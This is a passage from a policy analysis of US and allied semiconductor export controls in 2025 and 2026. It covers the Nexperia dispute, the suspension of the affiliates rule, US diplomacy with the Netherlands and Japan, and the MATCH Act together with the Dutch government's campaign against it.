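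The court's findings support the minister's account of the company, though not necessarily of his motives. In February 2026 it ordered a full investigation after finding that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest carelessly and seeing signs of other mismanagement (Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*). It said the minister's order had played no role in its decision. The two proceedings were not completely separate, because the Dutch state had joined the case as an interested party to explain the order, but the judges had their own evidence from the directors.

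In the same ruling, the court saw indications that the chief executive had changed strategy without internal consultation "under the threat of upcoming sanctions", and that Nexperia had stopped honouring its agreements with the ministry. If so, the prospect of the US rule helped cause the behaviour that led the Dutch to intervene.

The Dutch government most likely acted for its own reasons, in a crisis that American pressure had made worse, and hoped its action would also help Nexperia win an exemption. There is no public evidence that the US government asked for the order, but much of the evidence against Zhang Xuezheng is secret. Karremans said he had seen it and found it very convincing, and that publishing it could endanger sources. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on his word and on the court's provisional findings.

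The claim that the Dutch were left to deal with the consequences is stronger, and it doesn't depend on why they acted. The United States suspended its rule in exchange for concessions on rare earths and fentanyl. The Netherlands still had a dispute with China, and Nexperia's European and Chinese halves were still not cooperating.

The Dutch government probably caused some of that harm itself. Speaking for GroenLinks-PvdA, the MP Tom van der Lee argued that Karremans could have waited for the court and intervened only if it failed to act, which might have provoked China less. Karremans replied that he could not be sure anyone would bring a case, that the directors could withdraw it at any time, and that the court considers only the company's interests. In answers to parliamentary questions (Verouden, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025, *Vragen van de leden Verouden, Kouwenhoven en Saris*), he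 said the government had considered possible consequences beforehand but would not say whether it had foreseen a cut in supplies.

Washington's deal with Beijing also helped to restart the exports, so "abandoned" overstates how it treated the Dutch. But an ally could not have counted on this help. The Dutch government had to respond to a rule that Washington presented as necessary for national security, and Washington then suspended the rule in a trade deal.

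The episode did not loosen any Dutch control on chipmaking tools. The November 2025 amendment to the Dutch list, which freed no exports, took effect while the government was trying to persuade China to release Nexperia's chips. That was a likely time for Chinese pressure to produce a quiet concession on ASML's machines, but the published rules contain none.

### November 2026: a short extension and a divided company

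The suspension of the affiliates rule was due to end on 9 November 2026. Four days earlier, the US government filed a notice extending it to 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026)). The notice gives no reason for choosing two months instead of another year. China extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by the same two months, and attributed this to the latest round of trade talks with the United States (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)). The matching dates suggest that both governments were keeping the measures available as leverage in negotiations.

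Nexperia has effectively split in two. Techzine's *The consequences of the Nexperia saga so far*, drawing on an investigation by the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, reports that the Chinese arm, including the Dongguan plant, declared itself independent of the head office soon after the Dutch intervention. The Chinese arm began looking for other sources of wafers in late 2025, and by September 2026 it had gradually rebuilt its supply chain in China.

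This is close to what Karremans wanted to avoid, because China's need for European wafers was one side of the mutual dependence he was trying to preserve. He argued in December 2025 that China would have gained the technology much faster if he had let Zhang Xuezheng carry on. That is plausible, and Europe has kept its factories, but the dispute also gave the Chinese arm a much stronger reason to find new suppliers.

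Wingtech and Nexperia are now suing each other. Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) from Nexperia and others for carrying out what it calls discriminatory Dutch restrictions (Zhang (2026), *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*). In early November 2026 Nexperia announced a $2 billion claim against Wingtech, Zhang Xuezheng and its own Chinese arm. It accuses them of breaking internal agreements and building a competing supply chain, which Wingtech denies (Global Times (2026), *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*). A Dutch court also granted Nexperia an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU (Evertiq (2026), *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*).

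In mid-November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to interfere with the officials the court had appointed to oversee Nexperia. Those officials plan to ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake in the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The officials deny planning to break up Nexperia, but Wingtech says they have proposed separating the Chinese operations.

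A large enough sale could also settle Nexperia's problem with Washington. The court's administrator holds the voting rights for now, but Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares, and the affiliates rule depends on ownership. If the rule returns in January 2027, it will cover Nexperia again unless Washington grants an exclusion or Wingtech's stake falls below 50 per cent.

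## How Washington treated its allies, and how observers judged its commitments

The affiliates rule was the second US chip control that the Trump administration relaxed in 2025 while bargaining with Beijing. In July it had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 AI chip in China, three months after restricting those sales. During the same months, the administration was telling the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls and pulling out of some of the formal talks that the Biden administration had used to coordinate with allies.

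Many observers predicted that the allies would cooperate less as a result. By late 2026 the allies had adopted few of the new restrictions Washington wanted, but they had kept the old ones. American unreliability may not explain why they adopted so few, because the Dutch and Japanese governments were already resisting before Trump took office.

### Kessler's approach to allies

Jeffrey Kessler, Trump's nominee to run the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the Senate Banking Committee on 27 February that diplomacy and international cooperation were "an important element of effective export controls" (*Prepared Statement of Jeffrey I. Kessler*, 2025). A month later he told the bureau's staff that he was finished with much of that diplomacy.

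Kessler spoke at a closed meeting on 27 March, days after he took office. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek ‘Massive’ Increase in China Penalties* quotes a recording of the meeting. He said "we can't have another structured dialogue" and described the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, where the two sides had discussed export controls, as "like a curse word". He said Washington would first decide which controls it wanted allies to adopt and then "go and get it", with separate plans for allies that went along and those that didn't.

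Kessler's reason was speed. He put the US technological lead over China at 18 to 36 months and did not want to spend 12 of them in the council, "or doing that with Japan or something". On those figures, a year of talks would use up a third to two-thirds of the lead.

Talks probably did not cause most of the delay on chipmaking tools, which weakens this argument. The Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with Washington about three months after the US rules of October 2022, then took another six or seven months to bring their own controls into force. A blunter American request would not obviously have shortened that second stage.

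The change was also smaller than Kessler's two speeches suggest. In written answers to Senator Elizabeth Warren after the February hearing, Kessler called diplomacy "a first step" and said the government should also consider tariffs and other pressure to get allies to align. He thought US controls imposed without allies could sometimes act as a "pacesetter" for other countries. In March he kept the goal of matching controls but gave up on the formal talks.

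He sounded more conciliatory by 12 June, when he told a House subcommittee that the best outcome was for allies to impose matching controls willingly, according to Nimitz Tech's *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025), a newsletter's summary of the hearing. He also said diplomatic efforts to align Japan and the Netherlands were continuing. But he warned that the United States could not let other countries "undermine US export controls by backfilling", as van Gerven reported, and said it should consider the foreign direct product rule if allies would not act.

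Democrats in Congress had objected to the March remarks almost immediately. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, predicted that bullying partners while imposing tariffs on them would fail, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Democratic Lawmakers Fear BIS Will Harm Export Controls by Cutting Consultations*. He expected the United States to end up with unilateral controls that led to American job losses and did not constrain China. On 9 April, 11 Democrats on the House Select Committee on China asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick to keep the council going (Export Compliance Daily's *More Democratic Lawmakers Raise Concerns About BIS’s Approach to Allies* (2025)).

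In a letter of 27 May, Meeks and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, proposed small coalitions of the countries that dominate a particular technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Democrats Probing BIS Plan to Pivot Away From Export Control Forums*. For chips, South Korea and Taiwan would join the talks with the Netherlands and Japan. They wanted Washington to use the foreign direct product rule only "as a last resort", because overusing it could push foreign companies to drop their American suppliers. They also conceded that, despite Biden's efforts, allied controls "remain misaligned in key ways".

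Meeks and Lofgren feared that allies would hedge towards China, but their evidence was weak. They cited ASML's plan for a facility in China, which they said must have had European government support. The plan was apparently to expand its existing Beijing service centre, which a company can do without a government's backing. They also cited economic talks among China, Japan and South Korea, the first in five years. Japan approved its new chip controls that same spring, so trade talks with China had not stopped it from restricting exports there.

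The bureau's threats to allies grew sharper in 2025, but it did less to carry them out. Kessler's plan for allies that refused never became visible that year. Washington left the allied exemption in place, and it is not known to have imposed a tariff on any ally over sales of chipmaking tools. In June, Kessler said he had no more chip measures against China immediately in view. In January 2026, *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint) observed that the bureau was issuing new rules more slowly and had lost many of its experienced officials.

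By 2026, Kessler was emphasising what the bureau could do by itself. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the bureau's penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and asked for money to raise the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. His written testimony did not mention aligning allied controls with US ones. Extra officials could catch more illegal shipments, but they could not stop ASML or Tokyo Electron from making sales that Dutch or Japanese law allows and US law exempts.

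Nine days later, Warren (2026), a Commerce Department official (not the senator) nominated for a new post at the bureau, promised "close coordination with our allies and partners". Kessler had made much the same promise a month before his staff meeting, so Warren's promise is weak evidence of another change in policy.

### Which forums stopped meeting

Allied officials had wanted more consultation. On 19 March 2025, eight days before Kessler's staff meeting, officials from the EU, Japan and South Korea spoke at the bureau's annual conference. The South Korean officials said that the "best enforcement comes from the best collaboration", according to Learn Export Compliance's *37th Annual BIS Update Conference Daily Breakdown* (2025).

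The American retreat from these forums was real but uneven.

| Forum | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| US-EU Trade and Technology Council | Last known high-level meeting in April 2024; Kessler ended the bureau's part in March 2025 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Still meeting; held its annual plenary in December 2025 |
| Direct talks with the Netherlands and Japan | Continued into 2026 without a known agreement on new controls |
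| Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI and chip supply chains | New; Japan and South Korea joined before the Netherlands, which joined in June 2026 |

The Trade and Technology Council is the only forum that clearly stopped, and its schedule was already light before Trump's officials took over. Senior officials had last met in Belgium on 5 April 2024 and had planned only "technical work" until that year's elections, according to Export Compliance Daily's *TTC Highlights Progress on Export Licensing; US Stresses Enforcement* (2024). When Kessler denounced the council, it had gone almost a year without a known high-level meeting.

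The loss of the council probably mattered less for chipmaking tools than for other export controls, because the United States had negotiated the 2023 controls on those tools directly with the Dutch and Japanese governments. The Democrats on the Select Committee praised the council for coordinating restrictions on Russia after the 2022 invasion, and it also kept the bureau in regular contact with the European Commission.

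Kessler also called the Wassenaar Arrangement "less effective and less relevant". The bureau had recently paused approvals for staff to travel to the arrangement's meetings, though Kessler said he was reviewing the spending and had not formally rejected any request. The members nevertheless met in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025 under a Japanese chair and updated their control lists, according to the arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The statement still lists the United States among the 42 participating states but does not identify which of them attended.

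The list changes in that statement cover items such as lasers, cameras and parachutes, and the statement mentions no chipmaking tools. This supports Kessler's complaint that the arrangement was of little use against China. It also means that a smaller American role there would have done little harm to controls on chipmaking tools, since Russia can block new items and the allies had already been acting outside the arrangement.

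It is less clear what happened to smaller groups, such as the three-way talks with Japan and South Korea. Meeks and Lofgren asked Lutnick to tell them by 5 June which of these groups the Commerce Department still took part in. He does not appear to have replied publicly.

In spring 2025 the Trump administration removed one source of friction with allies by rescinding the AI diffusion rule. The outgoing Biden administration had issued the rule in January, capping exports of advanced AI chips to many countries, including some EU members. Kessler told Congress in June that the rule had been too burdensome and had caused diplomatic problems.

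### Why the H20 decision worried supporters of the controls

In July 2025, American officials said they would allow Nvidia to sell its H20 chip in China in exchange for China easing its restrictions on some rare earths. In August, Trump added a condition that Nvidia and its rival AMD pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from the chips they sold in China. The July decision did not change any rule on chipmaking tools, but it mattered because Washington had asked allies to give up sales to China for the sake of security and now seemed willing to trade away its own security controls.

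The United States had asked the Netherlands and Japan to match its national security controls. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies said in Export Compliance Daily's *US Approvals of H20 Chips Seen as Hurting Export Control Talks* (2025) that this appeal might no longer work, because Washington might soon decide to sell to China in return for a better trade deal. A group of former officials made a similar argument in a letter urging Trump to reverse the H20 decision, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025).

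The decision also undercut what Kessler had told Congress. In February, Senator Warren asked whether he would ever consider relaxing controls on a technology like semiconductors at Xi Jinping's request, and he answered "No". In June, just after attending trade talks with China in London, he said that the bureau based its controls solely on national security and foreign policy, not on trade negotiations.

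David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended H20 sales to China by saying the chip was not state of the art and that China might already have equivalents. Selling China older chips is also consistent with denying it the machines to make its own, because the sales can keep Chinese customers dependent on Nvidia while the machines would help China do without it. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that same month, still called for pressing allies to match US controls on chipmaking tools.

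But the administration made that defence less persuasive by linking the sales to rare earths. Although allies could accept that Washington had reassessed the risk of an older chip, they would find it harder to plan around a control that depended on what China offered in return.

Legis1 reported that a July 2026 hearing brought the first official confirmation that Nvidia had also begun shipping the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to China.

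### The CNAS trade war game

On 17 March 2025, ten days before Kessler's staff meeting, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) ran a one-day game that tried to simulate how allies would behave if Washington turned from confronting China to making a deal with it. *Game Over* (Kilcrease and Gertz, 2025) describes the game, which was mainly about how governments would respond to high US tariffs. Export controls were only a small part of it.

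The five teams represented the United States, China, Europe, North America (Canada and Mexico) and the rest of the world. The Netherlands was part of the European team, and Japan was part of the rest-of-the-world team. The players included former senior trade officials from the United States and other countries, military and regional experts, and former members of Trump's administration.

The game had three turns, set in April 2025, October 2025 and October 2026. The organisers imposed most of the tariffs themselves, and the US team could add or remove others. The other teams could retaliate, negotiate, make agreements without the United States, or offer concessions unrelated to tariffs. The organisers also played Trump, so they could overrule the US team at any time.

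At first the tariffs worked rather well for Washington. The European and North American teams offered to cooperate against China, for instance by screening Chinese investment more strictly, in return for access to the American market. The European team was also willing to join American sanctions on China.

Then the organisers, acting as Trump, posted on social media that the president wanted a "big, beautiful deal" with China. The US team had to pause or withdraw its harshest measures. The other teams stopped working on theirs until they knew what the deal would contain. Some measures against China survived in the final agreements, but in a much weaker form.

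Emily Kilcrease, who directs the CNAS programme that ran the game, told an audience in August 2025 that the country teams "froze" on reducing their dependence on China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to De-Risk From China*. She said none of them wanted to think seriously about it once the United States had stopped pushing. She thought Japan and the Netherlands, after years of American requests for export controls, now had to ask how long the US position would last.

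"Froze" describes the middle of the game better than the end, since the teams eventually agreed on some measures. The freeze also applied to new measures, and Kilcrease and Gertz do not describe any team dismantling a control it already had. If the game is a guide to allied chip policy, it suggests that allies would delay new controls rather than weaken existing ones.

The CNAS game is only a rough guide. CNAS ran it once, with one group of players, and Kilcrease and Gertz caution against treating the result as a prediction. The organisers chose when to announce the deal with China, so the game shows how these players reacted to a reversal but not how likely a reversal was. Joining new sanctions on China also differs from keeping an existing licence requirement for scanners, which requires no new decision.

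The US team did surprisingly well in the game, reaching agreements with Europe, North America and several other countries. Kilcrease and Gertz concluded that high tariffs could produce cooperation against China if Washington kept them steady and removed them in return for concessions. They thought Trump's abrupt changes to actual tariffs had made such cooperation much harder to achieve.

Kilcrease and Gertz were gloomier a year later. CNAS's *A Year After Liberation Day, Can Trump’s Trade Wars Be Salvaged?* (2026) argues that coercion works only if a government that gives in can expect to be safe from further threats. European leaders had accepted a lopsided trade deal in the summer of 2025, but Trump still threatened them with trade penalties over Greenland. Kilcrease and Gertz wrote that the allies had little trust in American leadership and that many were working harder to reduce their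 dependence on America than on China.

This is good evidence that relations worsened, but it concerns trade more than chip controls. The main example was the EU's trade agreement with India. A European government can look for other export markets and still refuse to let ASML sell its best machines to China.

### What other observers expected

Several European analysts thought the H20 decision would make the allies less willing to restrict their own companies. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) noted that earlier administrations had used a lot of political capital to persuade the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to accept lost sales and Chinese anger. If Washington undermined the security argument behind those requests, it might struggle to make credible requests like them again. Policymakers had also told the British think tank they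 worried about forced technology transfer, for example if Washington pressed ASML to set up operations in the United States.

The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank on US-European relations, published a range of opinions on the 15 per cent deal. Elly Rostoum thought that selling licences defeated the strategic purpose of the controls. She said the message to the Dutch government and ASML was "you're on your own", since Europeans had little reason to give up sales to China if Washington was charging for export licences. Christopher Cytera, who has worked in the chip industry for decades, thought the controls themselves were counterproductive in the long run because they drive the target country to develop its own technology. Their colleague Matthew Eitel saw the deal more as a new way for Trump to influence American companies than as the end of export controls.

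In *Nvidia and AMD's 'special treatment' from Trump* (Gordon, 2025), Mario Morales of the market research firm IDC predicted that some countries and companies would "break away" from American policy. Paul Triolo, the expert who had doubted that a servicing ban would work quickly, expected allies to welcome a retreat from the controls. He also said that Japanese and Dutch officials had resisted any serious alignment under Biden, but this overstates their resistance, given the control lists both countries adopted.

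Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, expected the coalition to last. He said the controls involved a complex group of countries, all of which would hesitate to disrupt the coalition because they could not be sure what would happen next. Ray Wang, a chip analyst at the Futurum Group, doubted that the Trump administration would easily give up the leverage the controls provided.

Miller's argument is persuasive for existing controls. A Dutch minister who removed scanners from the control list would risk American retaliation, criticism at home and a more capable Chinese chip industry, for sales that ASML did not urgently need. The same caution discourages new controls, because Beijing's reaction to them is also uncertain.

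Trade lawyers worried more that the rules would diverge. Tobias Ackermann, a German lawyer, predicted "a more fragmented system of export controls" in Export Compliance Daily's *Less US-EU Collaboration Could Mean More Export Control Divergence, Lawyers Say*. He said US and EU rules had been more or less the same but might not stay that way without regular talks. Caroline Watson, an American lawyer, had expected much more cooperation with the EU because recent US rules on foreign-made goods and AI chips directly affected European companies.

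Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator at the Asia Society Policy Institute, was more concerned about whether anyone could rely on a deal with Trump than about export controls. She told the CNAS event in August 2025 that US policy on China was still "a work in progress", with many conflicting steps, and that the administration's new trade deals were "very fragile". She wondered whether Washington had held off announcing a deal with Taiwan in case China objected.

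Opposition politicians in Japan had a similar worry about their country's trade deal, which the government had not secured in writing. One warned that the United States would "keep stretching the deal". They were complaining about tariffs and did not propose loosening chip controls. But a Japanese government that cannot rely on a US tariff promise has less reason to accept new limits on Tokyo Electron in exchange for one.

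Others thought pressure would achieve what consultation had not. In *Trump’s Unique Opportunity to Reset Export Control Policy on Semiconductors*, André Brunel, an American technology lawyer, dismissed the Dutch and Japanese controls as "two thin slices of salami". He complained that ASML and Tokyo Electron had taken business from American toolmakers while Biden was asking their governments for help. He wanted Trump, who was willing to impose tariffs on allies and question their military protection, to use both threats to make allied controls match American ones. Heid, the nominee to run the bureau's licensing side, also favoured considering tariffs against allies that backfilled (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Export Admin Nominee Advances, Eyes Frequent Updates to Export Controls* (2025)).

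The Dutch record partly supports this view. Van Gerven noted that Washington had already used the foreign direct product rule to curb ASML's business in China, and that the Dutch government later copied the restriction. But that pressure concerned only specific machines, and the administration applying it was also consulting the Dutch and not threatening them with tariffs. Brunel proposed putting the whole relationship at stake, which could win more concessions but could also make it politically harder for a Dutch or Japanese minister to agree.

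### How the predictions looked by late 2026

The table compares the main predictions with what governments actually did.

| Prediction in 2025 | Record by late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Washington would find it harder to win new controls (Kaushik, Chatham House) | Largely borne out: no new Dutch initiative on tools and no servicing limits; Japan added one type of chip |
| Allies would break away or hedge towards China (Morales, Meeks and Lofgren) | No sign of it in Dutch or Japanese control lists |
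| Allies would hesitate to disrupt the coalition (Miller) | Right about existing controls |
| US and EU controls would become more fragmented (Ackermann) | Not so far for the main chipmaking tools |
| Trade deals would be fragile (Cutler) | Largely right |
| Pressure would bring allies into line (Brunel) | Not so far, though Washington carried out few of its threats |

Kaushik and Chatham House were right that new controls would be hard to win, but this does not prove the H20 decision was the reason. The Dutch had backed away from servicing limits before Trump took office, and Japan had opposed curbs on CXMT during Biden's presidency.

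There is better evidence that the chip sales weakened Washington's case. In 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, cited Nvidia's H200 sales when he criticised American policy as contradictory. This is close to the loss of credibility that Kaushik had feared. Sjoerdsma might have opposed the American requests anyway, but the sales gave him an argument that his predecessors did not have in 2024.

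Ackermann's prediction of fragmented controls has been less accurate so far, at least within Europe. In April 2025 the EU issued a recommendation on coordinating its members' national export controls, and by May officials had agreed on a way to introduce temporary EU-wide controls on the most critical new technologies, according to the Council of the EU (2025). In November the EU added several Dutch chip-tool controls to its common list. Europe's rules on those tools became more uniform and stayed close to the American ones. Ackermann could still be right in the longer run, because the new list mostly reflected work governments had done before the transatlantic talks broke down.

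Worse relations with Washington also did not stop the allies from joining new American projects. Van Gerven reported that Sjoerdsma signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica in June 2026, during a visit on which he warned against "cooperation by force". The Dutch had signalled early that they wanted to join but waited until the EU was on board. Asia Business Daily's *Despite ASML Dispute, Netherlands Joins U.S. AI Alliance 'Pax Silica'* describes the decision as a choice to work with Washington on AI supply chains despite the disagreement over ASML.

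Pax Silica is about cooperation on supply chains, and joining it did not require the Dutch to stop ASML from servicing machines at SMIC. Dutch membership is therefore weak evidence of alignment on export controls. It is stronger evidence that the Netherlands was not turning to China, since a government that wanted to distance itself from Washington would be unlikely to join an American technology group during a dispute.

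The argument for pressuring allies has not been fairly tested. In 2025 Washington threatened its allies with tariffs for many reasons, so a Dutch minister could not assume that a concession on chipmaking tools would bring relief. Washington also kept the allied exemption in place, so the Dutch and Japanese risked little on chips by refusing. A clearer threat would include a list of the controls Washington wanted, a deadline and the consequences for companies like ASML if their governments refused. In 2026, members of Congress tried to write such a threat into law.

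## The MATCH Act and the allies' objections in 2026

On 2 April 2026 Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington state, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries 150 days to match US controls on chipmaking tools. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. Ten members of the House co-sponsored the bill, five from each party.

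US officials had already asked the allies for much of what the bill would require, and the allies had not agreed. The bill adds a deadline and a penalty, so the allies' reaction to it is some evidence of why they held back in 2025. As of 9 December 2026 the bill was not yet law, but the annual defence bill that the House was about to consider included a softened version.

### What happens on day 150

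As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would give the Commerce and State departments 60 days to list the tools and Chinese facilities it covers. The departments would start negotiating with the allies immediately.

Each ally would have to stop sales and servicing of the covered tools for almost all buyers in China. It would also have to cut off certain Chinese facilities completely, so that they could not buy even a basic allied tool or have one repaired.

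The covered tools include every immersion DUV scanner, whatever its overlay, which would end the argument over ASML's 1965i. They also include equipment for cryogenic (very low temperature) etching, for depositing cobalt, and for making the vertical connections through stacked chips. Officials would then add any tool or component that China does not produce in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Even non-immersion DUV scanners might qualify if officials decided that no Chinese company made a comparable one.

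The facilities to be cut off are:

- any Chinese fab that makes advanced chips
- any facility that SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei or Hua Hong (a Chinese contract chipmaker) owns, has ever owned, or directs
- the facilities of every Chinese toolmaker, and of companies with joint ventures or research agreements with any of these firms

Existing plants that belong to foreign companies are exempt, so Samsung and SK hynix could keep running theirs under the current US licences.

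Tokyo Electron can currently sell SMIC South a basic etching tool from Japan, repair the old one and send it a pump. Under the bill, Japan would have to forbid all three.

On day 150, officials would either certify to Congress that every supplier country had complied or name the ones that had not. The United States would then control covered tools shipped from the named countries to China, ban all sales from those countries to the listed facilities, and refuse licences for servicing there. It could do this by claiming jurisdiction over the tools, as it did in December 2024, or by forbidding the use of essential American components in tools bound for China. The second method could work well against ASML, whose American subsidiary Cymer makes the lasers for its DUV scanners.

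Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply. They could lift the US rules for an ally that complied later, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had "materially weakened" its controls.

Much of the bill orders the executive branch to use powers it already has. The Commerce Department created the allied exemption by regulation and could remove it the same way. The sponsors evidently doubted that it would, and the bill shows that by spring 2026 members of both parties wanted to take away the administration's choice between persuading allies and compelling them.

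ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the bill also aims to compel the executive branch to keep the core of the existing US controls on equipment and on advanced Chinese fabs. That would make it harder for a president to trade them away, as Trump did temporarily with the affiliates rule. Allies worried about American reliability should find this part reassuring, although the whole law would expire after five years.

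### The bill gets softer

Two weeks after Baumgartner introduced the bill, Freifeld reported for Reuters that its sponsors had scaled it back but kept a country-wide restriction on ASML's immersion machines. Baumgartner's new text was the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to TrendForce. Senators introduced a companion bill.

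| | Introduced, 2 April | Substitute, 20 April |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for allies to match | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Licences for sales | Refused | Presumption of refusal |
| Licences for servicing | Refused | Required, with no clear rule on refusing them |
| Immersion scanners | All, whatever their overlay | Still covered country-wide |
| Chinese chip firms covered by name | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if already under US restrictions |
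| Chinese toolmakers | All, plus their partners | All |

The change on servicing is the most important one for the Netherlands. The substitute would require allies to license the servicing of tools in advanced Chinese fabs, but it attaches a presumption of denial only to sales. A later clause requires officials to review servicing applications "under the same standard". That could mean the standard for sales, or that the United States and its allies must treat applications alike. Under the second reading, ASML could keep some engineers in China if it had a licence for the work.

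Dropping Huawei also narrows the bill. A Huawei fab that makes advanced chips would still be covered, because any advanced Chinese fab is. But the introduced text would also have covered any plant that Huawei had ever owned or directed, whatever it made. This responded to the problem McGuire had described of Huawei-linked fabs operating beside listed ones.

The substitute is more explicit about how Washington would enforce the law. It mentions removing the allied exemption and applying General Prohibition 10, the rule McGuire had proposed using to stop maintenance. The Commerce Department would also write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers to explain their obligations and the penalties for violating them.

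The MATCH Act also protects American toolmakers. Officials could not use the extra 60 days in a way that harmed American companies' technology leadership relative to allied companies, and the law would not direct them to adopt US controls that the allies' controls did not match in practice. These protections are a reasonable answer to backfilling, but they also give allied governments some reason to suspect a commercial motive.

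Baumgartner offered a third version on 16 June as an amendment to the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026)). It keeps the 240 days, requires US officials to consult allies when choosing the tools and fabs, and lets those officials report confidentially to Congress on whether allies have complied. A Dutch minister could then accept limits without a public defeat, much like the unpublished understanding of January 2023, but outsiders would find it harder to tell what anyone had agreed.

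### From the Senate package to the December text

In July, senators put the MATCH Act into a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill. They also added the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, and the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

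The defence bill then moved slowly. Senate Democrats voted against opening debate in July because of the bill's cost and their opposition to the war with Iran. When *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' bills in mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's.

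The MATCH Act's survival was still uncertain on the morning of 8 December, when IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) relayed Democratic senator Ruben Gallego's warning that the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out the same day and included the MATCH Act.

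The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) confirms that the final House version contains the same three chip bills that senators packaged in July, and reports that Congress was on track to pass them within days. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott had approved their inclusion the week before, shortly ahead of a hearing at which senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chip smuggling. The Nvidia scandal seems to have helped the MATCH Act a good deal, although it didn't involve lithography machines or the Dutch.

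McGuire, the former White House official who had audited the gaps a year earlier, told Reuters that the version of the MATCH Act in the final text was softer than the original. He said it would still force Washington to keep American technology out of several advanced tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). This resembles the earlier versions, which restricted American components. The report doesn't give the allies' deadline or list the tools. If the deadline is still 240 days and the bill becomes law at the end of December, the allies will have until late August 2027.

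As of mid-July, the White House had not publicly taken a position on any of the three bills, and it has made no known statement on the MATCH Act since. Its record is mixed. In 2025 it backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove the GAIN AI Act, a chip export measure, from that year's defence bill. But that measure dealt with Nvidia's chips, and the administration's AI Action Plan had called for pressing allies on chipmaking tools. Putting the MATCH Act in the defence bill also makes it harder to oppose, since Trump would have to veto the whole bill to stop it.

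### The Dutch campaign against the bill

The Dutch government lobbied against the bill for months before its language hardened. In June, cabinet members travelled to Washington to discuss the bill for the second time in a short period, and Sjoerdsma seemed mainly irritated after talks with his American counterpart, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

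By 18 November the government had formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and the economic risks for ASML, IO+ reported. The foreign ministry used the phrase "unacceptable between partners" in a statement to *Politico* about how far the bill would reach into ASML's sales in China, according to Stanciuc.

Sjoerdsma went further in a parliamentary debate on 26 November. Quell reported that he insisted the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", and said that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. The first phrase is a little more pointed in the original Dutch, which refers to having "de wet", the law, prescribed to the country (ANP's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026)).

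The claim that ASML could lose all its Chinese business is a worst case. The April texts definitely cover only its immersion scanners. Whether ASML could keep selling simpler scanners to makers of older chips would depend on how US officials applied the test of comparable Chinese production.

The same day, the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, also called on Congress not to pass the bill "in deze vorm" ("in this form"), according to ANP's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026). On 4 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that the cabinet would send Congress its own letter setting out its concerns (Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026)). He and Sjoerdsma had promised to do "everything in their power" to get the bill scrapped, IO+ reported.

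Sjoerdsma then cut short an official visit to Qatar to spend two days in Washington. Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, writes that he went to call for changes to the law, a more modest aim than scrapping it. Sjoerdsma's meetings were due to start on 9 December, the day after the House released the text, so he was late to influence the wording.

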